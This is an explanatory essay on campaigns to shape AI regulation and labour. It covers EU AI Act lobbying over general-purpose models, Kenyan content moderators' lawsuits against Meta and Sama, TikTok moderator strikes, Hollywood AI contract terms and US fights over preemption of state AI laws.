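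Some people were wary of the institute. Elon Musk, one of its donors, was drawing regulators' attention as the new owner of Twitter, and its links to effective altruism raised suspicion that it would distract lawmakers from more pressing problems. But the institute was also useful to people who did not share its fears. It runs a website about the Act and publishes a fortnightly bulletin of news about the law that anyone can read (for example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*).

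The EU Transparency Register, the public list of lobbyists in Brussels, has little information on what this work cost. According to LobbyFacts' page on another AI governance group, *The Future Society* (2024), organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. The institute's office had opened a few months earlier.

The German Lobbyregister is more informative about income. Its entry, *Future of Life Institute* (2026), lists about 38.5 million euros in donations in 2025, nearly all from an unrestricted gift by the Lightcone Foundation. The institute declared no spending on lobbying in Germany that year. The donations funded work around the world and arrived after lawmakers had finished the Act, so they can't show how much the institute spent on influencing the text. They do show that the institute depended unusually heavily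 on one donor.

### Two cases for one clause

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission. It also let a developer avoid these requirements by stating in the instructions that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes, unless the developer had good reason to expect misuse.

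In April 2023, while the Parliament was still preparing its position, eight researchers published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), a brief against such exemptions. They wrote on behalf of the Distributed AI Research Institute, the AI Now Institute (which studies the power of technology companies) and several other organisations. The Mozilla Foundation, which also took part, counted 57 individual and institutional signatories.

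They mainly argued that a large company could sell its model to thousands of smaller ones, earn money from every use, and leave the smaller companies responsible for harm that began with its own choice of data. They also argued that no change to the final product could fully remove a fault in the underlying model. The brief's examples were all present harms. Models had produced hate speech against minorities, and had memorised and repeated private information such as phone numbers and medical documents.

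The Future of Life Institute had made part of this case a year earlier. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) mentioned anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and a chatbot that had told someone to commit suicide. It gave more weight to the risk that one flaw in a widely used model could affect hundreds of products, and to the fact that GPT-3 had learned to write simple programs without being trained to. If developers can't predict a model's abilities, a law that applies only once a model is put to a dangerous use comes too late.

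By July 2023 the Future of Life Institute was more open about catastrophic risk. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) warned of models that could help small groups make chemical and biological weapons, and wanted the Act to cover systems that act and plan over long periods. They did not mention human extinction, and they still discussed discrimination. Lawmakers in Brussels already had a duty to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so they could more easily use arguments in those terms. Benford and Snow would call this appeal to existing values amplification.

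| Question | Future of Life Institute | April 2023 brief | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | All general-purpose systems, with no separate class for "foundation models" | All of them, including dull statistical models that predict health risks or allocate benefits | All models that can do "a wide range of distinct tasks", with extra duties for the most powerful |
| May developers use a disclaimer to escape? | No | No | Not from their duties for the model, but a developer that rules out high-risk uses need not give documents to a customer who ignores this |
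| Who checks a model? | An accredited outside body, before the model goes on sale | Broad scrutiny of the developer, with no reliance on narrow benchmarks | The developer |
| What happens after sale? | Developers check who their customers are and what they do with the model | The developer remains responsible for data and design | Developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents |
| Who supervises? | A new EU agency that consults civil society | Civil society and independent researchers help set the methods | An AI Office inside the Commission |

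The two sides agreed most on disclaimers. Both wanted lawmakers to delete the Council's exemption, which they said would push costs on to smaller companies. Their other remedies were compatible but different. Brakel and Uuk recommended that outside assessors audit across "a range of benchmarks". Gebru and colleagues warned that developers could pass narrow tests and still do harm, since a face recognition system can score well on average and badly for racial minorities. The customer checks might also worry a privacy group, because large AI companies would have to monitor what their customers do. Brakel and Uuk partly addressed this concern by limiting the checks to what is necessary and proportionate.

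The brief's signatories also came from both camps. They included Daniel Leufer of Access Now and Ben Winters of EPIC, as well as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and several staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute is not on the list. For most signatories, joining took about as much effort as signing a one-off letter, and they did not have to agree on why the models were dangerous.

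### Fenner's study of the split

*Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, by Lisa Sophie Fenner, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, examines how civil society organisations tried to influence the Act and why they chose different issues. From policy and campaign documents, Fenner found that long-established digital rights groups in Brussels treated fundamental rights as the most pressing matter, while newer groups devoted to AI wanted the Act to reduce existential risk. She attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors.

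The known facts about the two camps fit that explanation. EDRi had long worked on surveillance and data protection, and could treat AI as an extension of that work. The Future of Life Institute came to Brussels for the Act itself, had no national members to consult, and relied on wealthy donors interested in advanced AI. But these factors would all have pushed each camp in the same direction, so one comparison can't show which mattered most. Studying a rights group with a large grant for work on advanced models would be a better test.

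Fenner's 2026 version of the study compares two very active organisations in detail and describes the newer groups as based in the United States. She expects one idea of risk to prevail because civil society has little room to influence the EU. Comparing two organisations that exemplify the split is a good way to understand their reasoning, but it leaves out people in between, such as Shrishak and the mixed signatories of the April brief. The camps disagreed about which dangers mattered most but agreed that developers should be accountable for their models.

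### The Parliament's version and the companies' reply

In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed treating AI systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 67 meetings on AI between lobbyists and members of the Parliament that month, the most in any month that year (*Byte by byte*, 2023).

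The Parliament's text of June 2023 was milder. It created a category of "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Those whose models generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used. Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that the text covered such systems only "to a limited extent". The legal analysis *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) lists the text's reliance on benchmarks and on developers' own reports among its limitations.

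Companies considered the proposed rules for general-purpose models too strict. Microsoft asked governments to remove the references to independent experts, and Google wanted the rules to apply only to the most capable models in high-risk uses. Meta sent a 134-page document that set its own wording beside each institution's version, which few rights groups could have afforded to produce. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.

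### Three governments against the clause

The strongest challenge came from EU governments. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, had hired Cédric O, a former French digital minister, to run its relations with the EU. He helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, by Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha pressed their own governments, and that French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October. In November the three governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Developers would also publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can and cannot do.

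The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answered the proposal point by point. The governments said that the EU regulates products, not the technology inside them, and the institute replied that companies such as OpenAI sell access to the models themselves. It argued that companies can leave a voluntary code at any time, as Twitter had left the EU's code on disinformation. It added that model cards had existed since 2019 and rely on the developer's own judgement. The institute also cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 smaller companies and feared they would carry the burden. This made it harder to present the dispute as one between European business and campaigners.

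ControlAI, another existential-risk group, campaigned from November to December to draw press and public attention to the proposal. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour marathon, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

The deal kept binding rules but divided them into two levels. Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source developers have fewer duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models met in 2023. The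 definition of systemic risk covers both public safety and fundamental rights, so it includes each camp's concern.

### Who can take the credit

ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among the group's achievements. The exemption did fail, but ControlAI gives no evidence that its campaign changed a government's position or a negotiator's vote. The Parliament, whose approval the Act needed, had voted for binding rules in June, before the campaign began. Small businesses, the Future of Life Institute and rights groups also opposed the exemption. ControlAI probably made the proposal more embarrassing for the three governments, but any further effect is hard to establish.

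The Future of Life Institute has a better claim to have put general-purpose models on the agenda, because it was one of few organisations working on the question in 2021. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably came too late to have done so, since the Slovenian, French and final Council texts were by then finished or almost complete. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* cites Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter of the Act, who recalls that the Council was a week from finishing when ChatGPT appeared.

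Making an argument early does not prove influence, however. France had its own reason to make developers responsible, since most of them were American and their European customers would otherwise have paid for compliance. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, had made that argument before the French proposal, and the institute repeated it. Similar wording does not prove influence either. The institute's proposed definition of a general-purpose system is nearly identical to the Council's, but the institute was commenting on drafts the Council had been circulating since 2021.

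The launch of ChatGPT explains more of what happened in 2023. The Parliament had discussed general-purpose AI since the previous summer, but as late as February, *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) reported that both institutions had put off the hard questions. Within four months, the Parliament had adopted detailed duties. Mazzini blames "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", and Silicon Continent connects those scenarios to the institute's 2023 open letter. On this account, campaigners did affect the Act, but they got an audience because of ChatGPT's launch.

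Lobbying by European start-ups is the leading explanation for why the rules then became weaker. In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang Zijian (2025) reconstructs the decisions from June 2022 to December 2023. Wang argues that lawmakers resisted lobbying by the American companies until June 2023 and gave way only after Mistral and Aleph Alpha had won over their own governments. The start-ups had direct access to ministers, seemed more credible and shared the EU's wish to have its own technology.

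The sequence supports Wang Zijian's account of the last six months. That account fits the earlier period less well, because the Parliament had already dropped its plan to treat such systems as high-risk after the lobbying of March 2023. American companies also got some of what they had asked for. The final text requires no independent experts, as Microsoft wished, and reserves the heaviest duties for the most capable models, which was part of Google's proposal. Since the start-ups and the American companies wanted similar changes, the final text doesn't show whose influence produced them. The start-ups may have persuaded governments to demand changes that the larger companies had already proposed in writing.

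### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Unlike the codes the three governments had wanted, this one rests on binding duties, so a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the law. The Commission invited companies, researchers and civil society to comment on drafts written by independent experts. The code missed its May 2025 deadline. POLITICO (2025) reported that the Trump administration had criticised the draft's "flaws" and repeated many of American technology companies' complaints. Meyer (2025), in Fortune, reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission was weakening the rules under this pressure.

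In its June 2025 entry in the German lobby register (Lobbyregister), the Future of Life Institute said it wanted the code of practice to require testing by qualified, independent outsiders. The final code, published in July 2025, asks for outside evaluators for the most powerful models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator.

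Rights groups did worse. The code names four dangers that developers of the most powerful models must always analyse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The list does not include discrimination. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, but they decide whether those risks are serious enough to analyse in full. CDT Europe, which took part in the consultation, had objected to this ranking in earlier drafts. Fenner's prediction that one idea of risk would prevail therefore fits the code better than the Act, which included both.

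OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and models on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone these duties, so the EU now regulates the model a hiring tool is built on, although most rules for the tool itself do not apply until December 2027.

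## Strikes and lawsuits by content moderators

Campaigners in Brussels could persuade lawmakers and embarrass companies, but they could not stop a company's work, as workers can by striking. Workers can also sue over how a company treats them. Content moderators, who review social media posts and remove those that break a platform's rules, have tried both. Moderators in Nairobi have been suing Meta, the owner of Facebook, since 2022, and moderators in Berlin went on strike at TikTok in 2025.

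Content moderators' disputes are partly about AI. Software sends them the posts to judge and measures how fast they work, and their decisions help train other software that can do the same job.

### What moderators can withhold

If nobody removed videos of violence and sexual abuse, a platform would soon fill with them and advertisers would leave. Meta's moderators work at more than 20 sites and handle over two million posts a day, according to 2023 company figures in The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. Moderators also know how platforms apply their rules in practice and what the work does to people, which journalists and lawmakers can't easily find out from anyone else.

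Some moderators are harder to replace because of the languages they read. The Nairobi centre served eastern and southern Africa, so it needed people from many countries. But a moderator who moves to Kenya for the job may lose the right to live there if it ends. According to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, argued that most of her clients were migrants who would have to leave and would then struggle to pursue their case.

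Outsourcing weakens moderators further. *Kenya*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, describes how Meta uses contractors for this work instead of employing the moderators itself. If one contractor's staff strike, Meta can hire another contractor, and it can also argue that pay and conditions are the contractor's responsibility. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes workers "placed on the bench", meaning the contractor stops paying them but expects them to stay available.

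AI also threatens moderators' jobs. When a moderator marks a video as a threat of violence, the platform can store the video with that label and use many such examples to train a program to label new videos. The platform can then use the program for clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to people, so moderators' careful work helps reduce the number of moderators the platform needs. Software still has trouble with irony, new slang and languages with few training examples, but a company may decide that a small team at a cheaper contractor can deal with those.

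### How strikes and lawsuits differ from letters

Signing an open letter takes little effort or sacrifice, so an official who receives one can't tell how much the signatories care. Strikers lose pay and risk their jobs, which makes their complaint more credible. The employer also has to respond in some way, if only by finding other people to do the work.

However, unlike people who write a letter, strikers usually have to ask for something their employer can give. German courts protect strikes for aims that a union and an employer can settle in a collective agreement, but a strike to make the government pass a law is generally illegal. A union that wants safer platforms may therefore have to strike over pay or notice periods and raise user safety in speeches and interviews. Officials may then see the strike as a private dispute that requires nothing from them.

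A lawsuit can keep attention on a problem for longer, because a court has to deal with a valid claim and the defendant has to answer it, while a legislature can ignore a letter. People who cannot vote can also sue, which matters for migrant workers. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, a court is another venue for a group that cannot get a hearing from politicians. But judges decide only the questions in front of them, and a wealthy defendant can spend years disputing whether the court may hear the case.

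### Daniel Motaung and the first suit

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moved to Nairobi in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama then provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Sama dismissed Motaung after he tried to organise his colleagues into a union, and maintains that the dismissal was lawful. He later told his story to *TIME*, and Sama raised moderators' pay soon after the article appeared in February 2022.

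Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 on behalf of himself and other moderators. He accused them of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, breaking up the union and violating workers' privacy. A Kenyan law firm, Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, ran the case with help from Foxglove, a British non-profit that takes legal action against large technology companies.

A month later the companies asked the court to stop Motaung from talking to the press. Toussaint Nothias, a researcher at New York University, writes that about 80 non-profit organisations then supported him, including leading human rights and digital rights groups. The request probably made it easier for them to support the case, because a dispute about wages and counselling now also concerned whether a worker may speak publicly about a powerful company. Many of these groups already worked on freedom of expression.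 Unlike most of the joint letters in Brussels, this effort supported people who were already in court.

The companies first argued that the court should not hear the case. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) records Sama's objection that Motaung was a foreigner who did not live in Kenya. Meta argued that its American and Irish companies do no business in Kenya and that Kenyan law does not apply to them. Motaung's lawyers replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's tax on digital services.

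In February 2023 the labour court refused to remove Meta from the case. Nothias attributes this to the evidence about Meta's business in Kenya, but in the part of the ruling that the appeal judges quoted, the judge said only that it was fair to let Motaung apply for the permission he needed to serve papers on companies abroad. He got that permission in January 2024, 20 months after he sued.

### The mass dismissal

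In January 2023 Sama told its Facebook moderators it was leaving the moderation business and would end their jobs. The moderators learned that Meta was moving the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg company. They said the redundancy was a sham to punish them for Motaung's suit, and that Majorel was refusing to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. Sama said it had not singled anyone out, because it was abolishing every moderation job.

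The moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel in March 2023. News reports give between 183 and 187 plaintiffs, and the court records explain most of the difference. Forty-three people filed the petition, and the court let 133 more join in April, for a total of 176. The appeal judges later listed 184 moderators. One appeal is titled "Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others", but three of those 187 parties are companies, so the figure of 187 plaintiffs may come from the title. A December 2023 ruling names "Arendse & 182 others", or 183.

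On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. A union limited to Sama would have lost all its members when Sama gave up the work, but this one could keep representing moderators as they moved between contractors. However, a Kenyan employer only has to recognise a union that represents a majority of the workers it could cover, and these workers were spread over several companies or out of work. In practice, the lawsuits did much of what a union would have done through bargaining.

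### Who is the employer?

On 2 June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and that Sama was only its agent. The appeal judges quoted his reasoning at length in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). He found that Meta owned the work, provided the software the moderators used, set the rules, tracked their performance digitally and based their pay on the results. Sama recruited and trained the moderators and provided their workplace, a role he compared to that of a personnel department. Neither company had given the court much evidence about the contract between them.

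Judge Ongaya also made temporary orders, to last until the full trial. The companies had to keep the moderators in their jobs and replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical and psychiatric care. Meta could not give the work to Majorel unless the existing moderators kept their jobs, and Majorel could not reject people for having worked for Sama.

Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* called the decision probably the first of its kind in the world. If Meta is the employer, it keeps its obligations when it changes contractors, and other technology companies that outsource moderation could face the same claim. The court also accepted that the work was "inherently hazardous" to mental health, as moderators had said for years.

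The moderators gained less from it in practice. They went back to court, saying the companies were still not paying them. Meta agreed in August 2023 to try mediation under a former chief justice, but the talks collapsed in October, and in December the court refused to hold the company in contempt. Majorel's lawyer later told the appeal judges that the company could not do any moderation while the orders lasted and had dismissed more than 200 of its own staff.

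On 20 September 2024, the same three judges of the Court of Appeal gave two judgments. In one, they rejected Meta's attempt to be removed from both lawsuits, because whether it did business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators were questions of fact for a trial. In the other, they set aside the entire June 2023 ruling. They held that Judge Ongaya had in effect written a final judgment before anyone had cross-examined the witnesses, and that this could prejudice a fair trial. They objected to the order on medical care partly because the companies said the moderators had produced only one medical report, about a case of insomnia.

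| Date | Decision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta stays in Motaung's suit | Upheld in September 2024 |
| April 2023 | Meta stays in the suit over the mass dismissal, and a temporary ban on the dismissals continues | Upheld in September 2024, after the temporary ban had run out |
| June 2023 | Meta is the principal employer; the companies must keep the moderators in work and give them medical care | Set aside in September 2024 |
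| April 2026 | Witnesses for Meta and Sama must face cross-examination | Leads to the full hearing |

People who know only one of these judgments can easily get the case wrong. Foxglove's *Big win in Kenya!* celebrates the first and does not mention the second. Nothias's 2026 summary describes the employer ruling without saying that it no longer stands. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, reports both. The Court of Appeal left open whether Meta was the employer, and a trial could still reach the same conclusion as Judge Ongaya.

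In December 2024 the moderators strengthened their medical evidence by filing reports from a psychiatrist who had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. Meta planned to appeal to the Supreme Court and asked the labour court to suspend the case in the meantime. According to Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*, the judge refused because he had no power to question the Court of Appeal's decision.

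The labour court was due to rule in both suits on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decision, as Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reports. In April the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination on a sworn statement. According to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, the moderators dispute her claims that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system contained no surveillance features. Witnesses for Sama and for Kenya's workplace safety authorities must also appear. The cross-examination matters because Judge Ongaya had based his ruling on Meta's digital supervision, and the Court of Appeal had complained that nobody had tested such evidence. The lawsuits allowed the moderators to have a Meta director questioned under oath, which they could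 not have achieved with a petition or open letter.

### How the cases reached Kenya's politicians

Judge Ongaya had also tried to put content moderation on the government's agenda as a general policy problem. He ordered public bodies, including the ministries of labour and health, to review whether Kenyan law protects people who do digital work and to report on possible improvements. The Central Organisation of Trade Unions, Kenya's main union federation, was to take part. The Court of Appeal cancelled this order along with the rest.

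Sama complained to Kenya's president about the lawsuits, according to Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*. In December 2024 he announced that he would change the law to protect Sama from such suits, according to tech workers cited in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*. Thirty-five workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing drivers, went to court to stop a bill that they said put technology companies first. They complained that the Senate had held no public hearings. The majority leader in parliament had confirmed that companies were threatening to withdraw their investments from Kenya unless the bill passed.

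The moderators had got the attention of the country's most powerful politician, but he accepted the company's account of the problem. They objected to a foreign company avoiding responsibility for the people doing its work, while the government saw a lawsuit that might drive away jobs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's wish for outsourcing jobs has in effect put the government on Meta's side. Atieno and colleagues counted at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the Kenyan state and large technology companies since 2023, so the government may have reasons besides jobs for siding with Meta.

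In April 2026 Sama announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people, most of them AI trainers, because its contract with Meta had ended. A politician who blames the lawsuits for scaring off investors could cite the layoffs, although a client can end a contract for many reasons. The Oversight Lab, the digital rights group that supported the challenge to the bill, instead asked the government to intervene and to rethink its reliance on outsourcing, according to HapaKenya's *The Oversight Lab blasts Meta, Sama following 1108 layoffs in Kenya* (2026).

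Some of the dismissed workers have now sued as well. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 people are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, from Meta and Sama. They say they had to classify violent and sexual videos, some of them recorded with Meta's smart glasses, to train its AI. They also want the court to cancel the non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to discuss the work. Such agreements protect a company from legislation as well as lawsuits, because legislators can hardly act on problems that workers are not allowed to describe.

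In a separate Nairobi case about user safety, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, accuse Meta of spreading hatred during the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022. Abrham Meareg, one of the Ethiopians, lost his father, a chemistry professor who was shot dead after Facebook posts attacked him. The plaintiffs want a $1.6 billion fund for victims and more moderators with the right languages and local knowledge. Mutemi, who represents the moderators, has also led this case, with Foxglove's support. She therefore links workers and users, whose demands fit together because a moderator with time and proper care is more likely to catch a dangerous post.

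According to Gathimba, the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for arguments over new evidence. That month the Oversight Lab again called for compensation for the workers and stricter rules for outsourcing companies, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

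### The TikTok strikes in Berlin

The Berlin moderators were in a stronger legal position because TikTok employed them directly. In 2025 the company planned to close its trust and safety department in the city, which had about 150 jobs, and give the work to AI and outside contractors. The services union ver.di called strikes in July and September, demanding longer notice periods and severance of three years' pay.

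Making these demands meant accepting, in effect, that the jobs would go. German law helps explain why. An employer that closes a department has to consult the works council, which staff elect to represent them. The council cannot veto the closure, but it can insist on a compensation plan, and an arbitration board can impose one if the two sides disagree. Since a 2007 Federal Labour Court ruling, a union may also strike for such compensation. Both the council and the union can therefore win money more easily than a limit on AI.

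In public, ver.di made the broader argument that replacing experienced moderators with software and contractors would put TikTok's users, many of them young, at risk. This is frame bridging, since it connects workers' interest in their jobs with parents' interest in what their children see. It also gave people outside the company a reason to care about 150 jobs.

TikTok said that it was reorganising to work more efficiently and would keep its users safe. The same summer, it said that automated systems took down more than 85 percent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't show how many harmful videos the software missed or how many harmless ones it took down, which were the errors that worried ver.di.

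TikTok refused to negotiate with ver.di, and the strikes did not make it drop its plan. It could deal with the works council instead, which could only win compensation for the people who lost their jobs. The dispute therefore produced no rule on how TikTok may use AI in moderation.

The union could base its argument on the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users and to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language. It also bars platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. But the law sets no minimum number of moderators, so TikTok could cut its German-speaking staff, report the lower figure and argue that its software made up the difference. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, opened no case over the Berlin job cuts during the strikes. The AI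 Act was little help either, because its rules on AI at work cover software that hires, manages or monitors people, not software that does their work.

Moderators in Germany had earlier reached lawmakers without striking. In March 2023, ver.di, Foxglove and the Berlin group Superrr Lab brought moderators from several platforms together to draw up common demands. That June, Cengiz Haksöz, who moderated for Meta at the contractor Telus in Essen, described the work to the digital affairs committee of the German parliament. Telus then barred him from its offices. He presented moderation as a matter for legislation more directly than the TikTok strikes could, but no law on moderators' working conditions followed.

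In Britain, the argument about users reached Parliament. In August 2025 TikTok told several hundred people in its London trust and safety team that their jobs were at risk, shortly before they were due to vote on whether to have a union. Unions took the matter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and she asked TikTok to explain how it would protect users with fewer moderators. A committee can demand answers and publish them, but it can't reverse job cuts. Former moderators later began legal action with Foxglove's help, accusing TikTok of trying to break up their union, which the company denies.

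### Limits on AI in Hollywood contracts

The American film and television strikes of 2023 show what workers with more bargaining power than content moderators can get. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for almost four months. Under the writers' contract, studios cannot treat AI-written text as a writer's source material or make writers use AI, and must tell writers when material given to them was generated by AI. Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Neither union stopped studios from using AI, and the writers postponed the dispute over training AI on their scripts. The unions already had contracts covering most of the industry, so a studio could not avoid them by changing contractors, and most production stopped without writers and actors. A moderation strike at one site affects a small part of a platform,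 which can send the posts elsewhere. The actors' strike also made digital replicas a familiar subject and produced wording that the studios accepted. In 2024 California passed two laws on replicas with SAG-AFTRA's support, one of which protects performers from contracts that vaguely sign away the right to copy them.

### Alliances across borders

Moderators in different countries often work for the same platform, so when one group makes gains, the company may send work to another. In April 2025, unions from countries including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey, Poland and Colombia met in Nairobi to launch the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, organises the alliance.

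The alliance published standards in June 2025. It wants companies to limit how long moderators look at disturbing material, drop unrealistic targets and pay for mental health care that continues after people leave the job. The standards are aimed at platforms as well as their contractors, because a contractor that spends more on care may lose its contract to a cheaper rival. They are voluntary, but a union can use them in negotiations, and a lawyer can cite them to argue that better protection is possible.

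In December 2022, UNI Global Union also signed a formal agreement on workers' right to organise with the French outsourcing company Teleperformance, to begin in a few countries. The following year Teleperformance bought Majorel, the company that had replaced Sama in Nairobi. Platforms have not signed the agreement, so they can still move their work to a contractor that has not signed one.

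## How the fight over state AI laws brought US groups together

American unions, parents' groups, conservative Christians and people who fear human extinction gained a common opponent in 2025, when technology companies and their supporters in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. These groups had no tie like the one between content moderators in different countries, who became allies because they worked for the same platforms. Congress had passed no general AI law, so nearly all the rules American campaigners had won came from states or cities. Each camp stood to lose something from preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

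### California's SB 1047

Unions and existential-risk groups had both supported a California bill a year earlier. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the number at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued over disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

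SB 1047 had three sponsors from different camps: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the California branch of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The best-known union supporter was SAG-AFTRA, which asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. SB 1047 did not address actors' jobs or likenesses, but the union gave up little by supporting it, because the union's own two bills on digital replicas were separate. Newsom signed those two on 17 September 2024 and vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later.

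Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress had opposed SB 1047. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for high-risk decisions. Rights groups in Brussels had similarly argued about the EU's draft that danger depends partly on use, so a governor could use their argument against another camp's bill. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require outside audits. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, so existential-risk groups now had state laws of their own to defend.

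### An alliance that only had to say no

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Civil rights groups stood to lose Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, and SAG-AFTRA stood to lose the replica laws. Parents' groups feared losing laws on children and chatbots, and existential-risk groups feared the bill would block any future version of SB 1047. Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, defended her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices.

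These groups could oppose a moratorium together without agreeing on what a good AI law would contain. In the invented example of bills A, B and C, each addition that pleased one group drove another away. Opposing a moratorium requires no such bargaining, because each group keeps what it has and none has to accept a partner's remedy.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The vote shows that the moratorium had lost its majority, but the margin overstates senators' support for strong state laws. Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, and then abandoned it. Once the measure was clearly going to fail, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

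| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November to December 2025 | A clause in the annual defence bill | Congressional leaders left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order by President Trump | The Justice Department got a task force to challenge state laws in court |
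| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year freeze | Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected |
| September 2026 | A draft under negotiation in the Senate | Twenty organisations asked Senate leaders to protect state laws |

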